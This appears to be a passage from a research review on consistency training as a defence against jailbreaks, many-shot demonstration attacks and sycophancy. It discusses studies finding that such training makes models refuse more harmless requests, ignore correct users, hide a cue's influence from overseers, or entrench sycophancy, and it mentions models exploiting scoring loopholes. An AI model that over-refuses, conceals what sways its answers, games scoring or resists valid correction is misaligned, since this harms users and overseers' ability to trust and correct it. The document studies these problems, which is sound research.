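Matching replies stopped most of the jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The model may partly have learned to refuse whenever a prompt looks like a jailbreak, rather than to ignore the added text. The harmless requests come from small sets designed to look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these results suggest. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the refusals, but they did not test this.

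Ackerman and Panickssery used a similar approach against long runs of demonstrations, training Llama 3.1 8B on prompts full of bad examples followed by appropriate replies. Combined with stripping out fake turn markers, this training eliminated or greatly reduced the effect of the demonstrations without increasing wrongful refusals. Earlier training by Anil and colleagues had hardly affected how fast a model learned from the demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better because its data included prompts with the markers already stripped out. Without those prompts, their trained model did not generalise beyond its training set.

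This suggests that the model had not learned to infer why someone was showing it the demonstrations. If it had, it would not have needed separate examples for each way of labelling the turns. Both methods are therefore better described as removing particular kinds of evidence than as teaching the model to infer the sender's purpose, so an attacker can look for a kind that the training didn't cover.

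### What a stubborn persona costs

A persona that ignores context would serve many people badly. Suppose the pirate the games company wants has a prior of 1 in a million. If context could multiply the pirate's odds by at most 100, its posterior would stay below 0.01%, so no system prompt could make the model play the pirate.

The usual reply is that developers should keep the Assistant's values constant and let its manner vary. Minder and colleagues define a persona this way: someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values stay the same. There is some evidence that this separation is possible. When Lu and colleagues applied activation capping to a conversation that cast Qwen as a broker of insider information, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

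A novelist's villain is a harder case, because the villain's lines have to express bad values. The model would have to remain an Assistant who is writing a villain, but its text can look the same as if it had become the villain. The refusals of harmless requests in Irpan and colleagues' tests show that training can make a model more likely to refuse without making it better at telling the two apart.

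A model trained to hold its persona may also resist correction from people who are right. Consistency training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, teaches a model to give the same answer even when the user suggests a different one. The suggestion is always wrong in the training data, but a real user who disputes a drug dose may be a pharmacist who is right. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to ignore too much. A developer could reduce this risk by including correct suggestions in the training data and rewarding the model for responding to reasons. Developers can also still correct a model by changing its weights, and the experiment by Baines and colleagues, which used 164 examples, suggests that this can take very little data.

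To correct a model, however, people have to notice what is influencing it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that training a model to reproduce the replies it gave without a misleading cue can hide the cue's influence without removing it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B multiple-choice questions with cues that favoured a wrong answer. After training, the models mentioned the cue much less often in cases where it still swayed them. This makes sense because the target replies came from prompts without the cue, so they never mentioned it.

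Their alternative matches only how often the model chooses the suggested answer. Let p be that rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it, and let T be 1 if a particular reply chooses the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for the reply is

−(p − p₀) × (T − p)

If the model gives the answer the cue suggests 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a reply that follows the cue scores −0.21 and one that doesn't scores +0.14, whatever the reply says about the cue. Training on these scores reduced the influence of kinds of cue not used in training at least as well as matching whole replies did, and the models did not become significantly less likely to mention the cue. The method needed only 64 training questions, but the model had to answer each one 128 times with the cue and 128 times without.

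Consistency training can also entrench a flaw in the default persona. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models various flaws and then applied consistency training. In models that exploited loopholes in how tasks were scored, matching activations cut this behaviour by 55 percentage points and matching replies cut it by 49. But in models that were already sycophantic, matching activations raised sycophancy by 19 points and matching replies raised it by 10, though the smaller increase was not statistically reliable. The sycophantic models often agreed with users even without the added cue, so the training taught them to agree more consistently. Africa and Mani suggest that exploiting loopholes was easier to suppress because it varied much more from one prompt to the next.

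Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem in their jailbreak experiments by training only on requests that the model already refused in their plain form. The order of training may help too. Africa and Mani found that consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but had almost no average effect on the instruction-tuned ones. They recommend fixing stable flaws such as sycophancy first and testing the model again afterwards. That only works for flaws the developer knows about, and testers have fewer chances to discover the others in a model that behaves the same way in every context.
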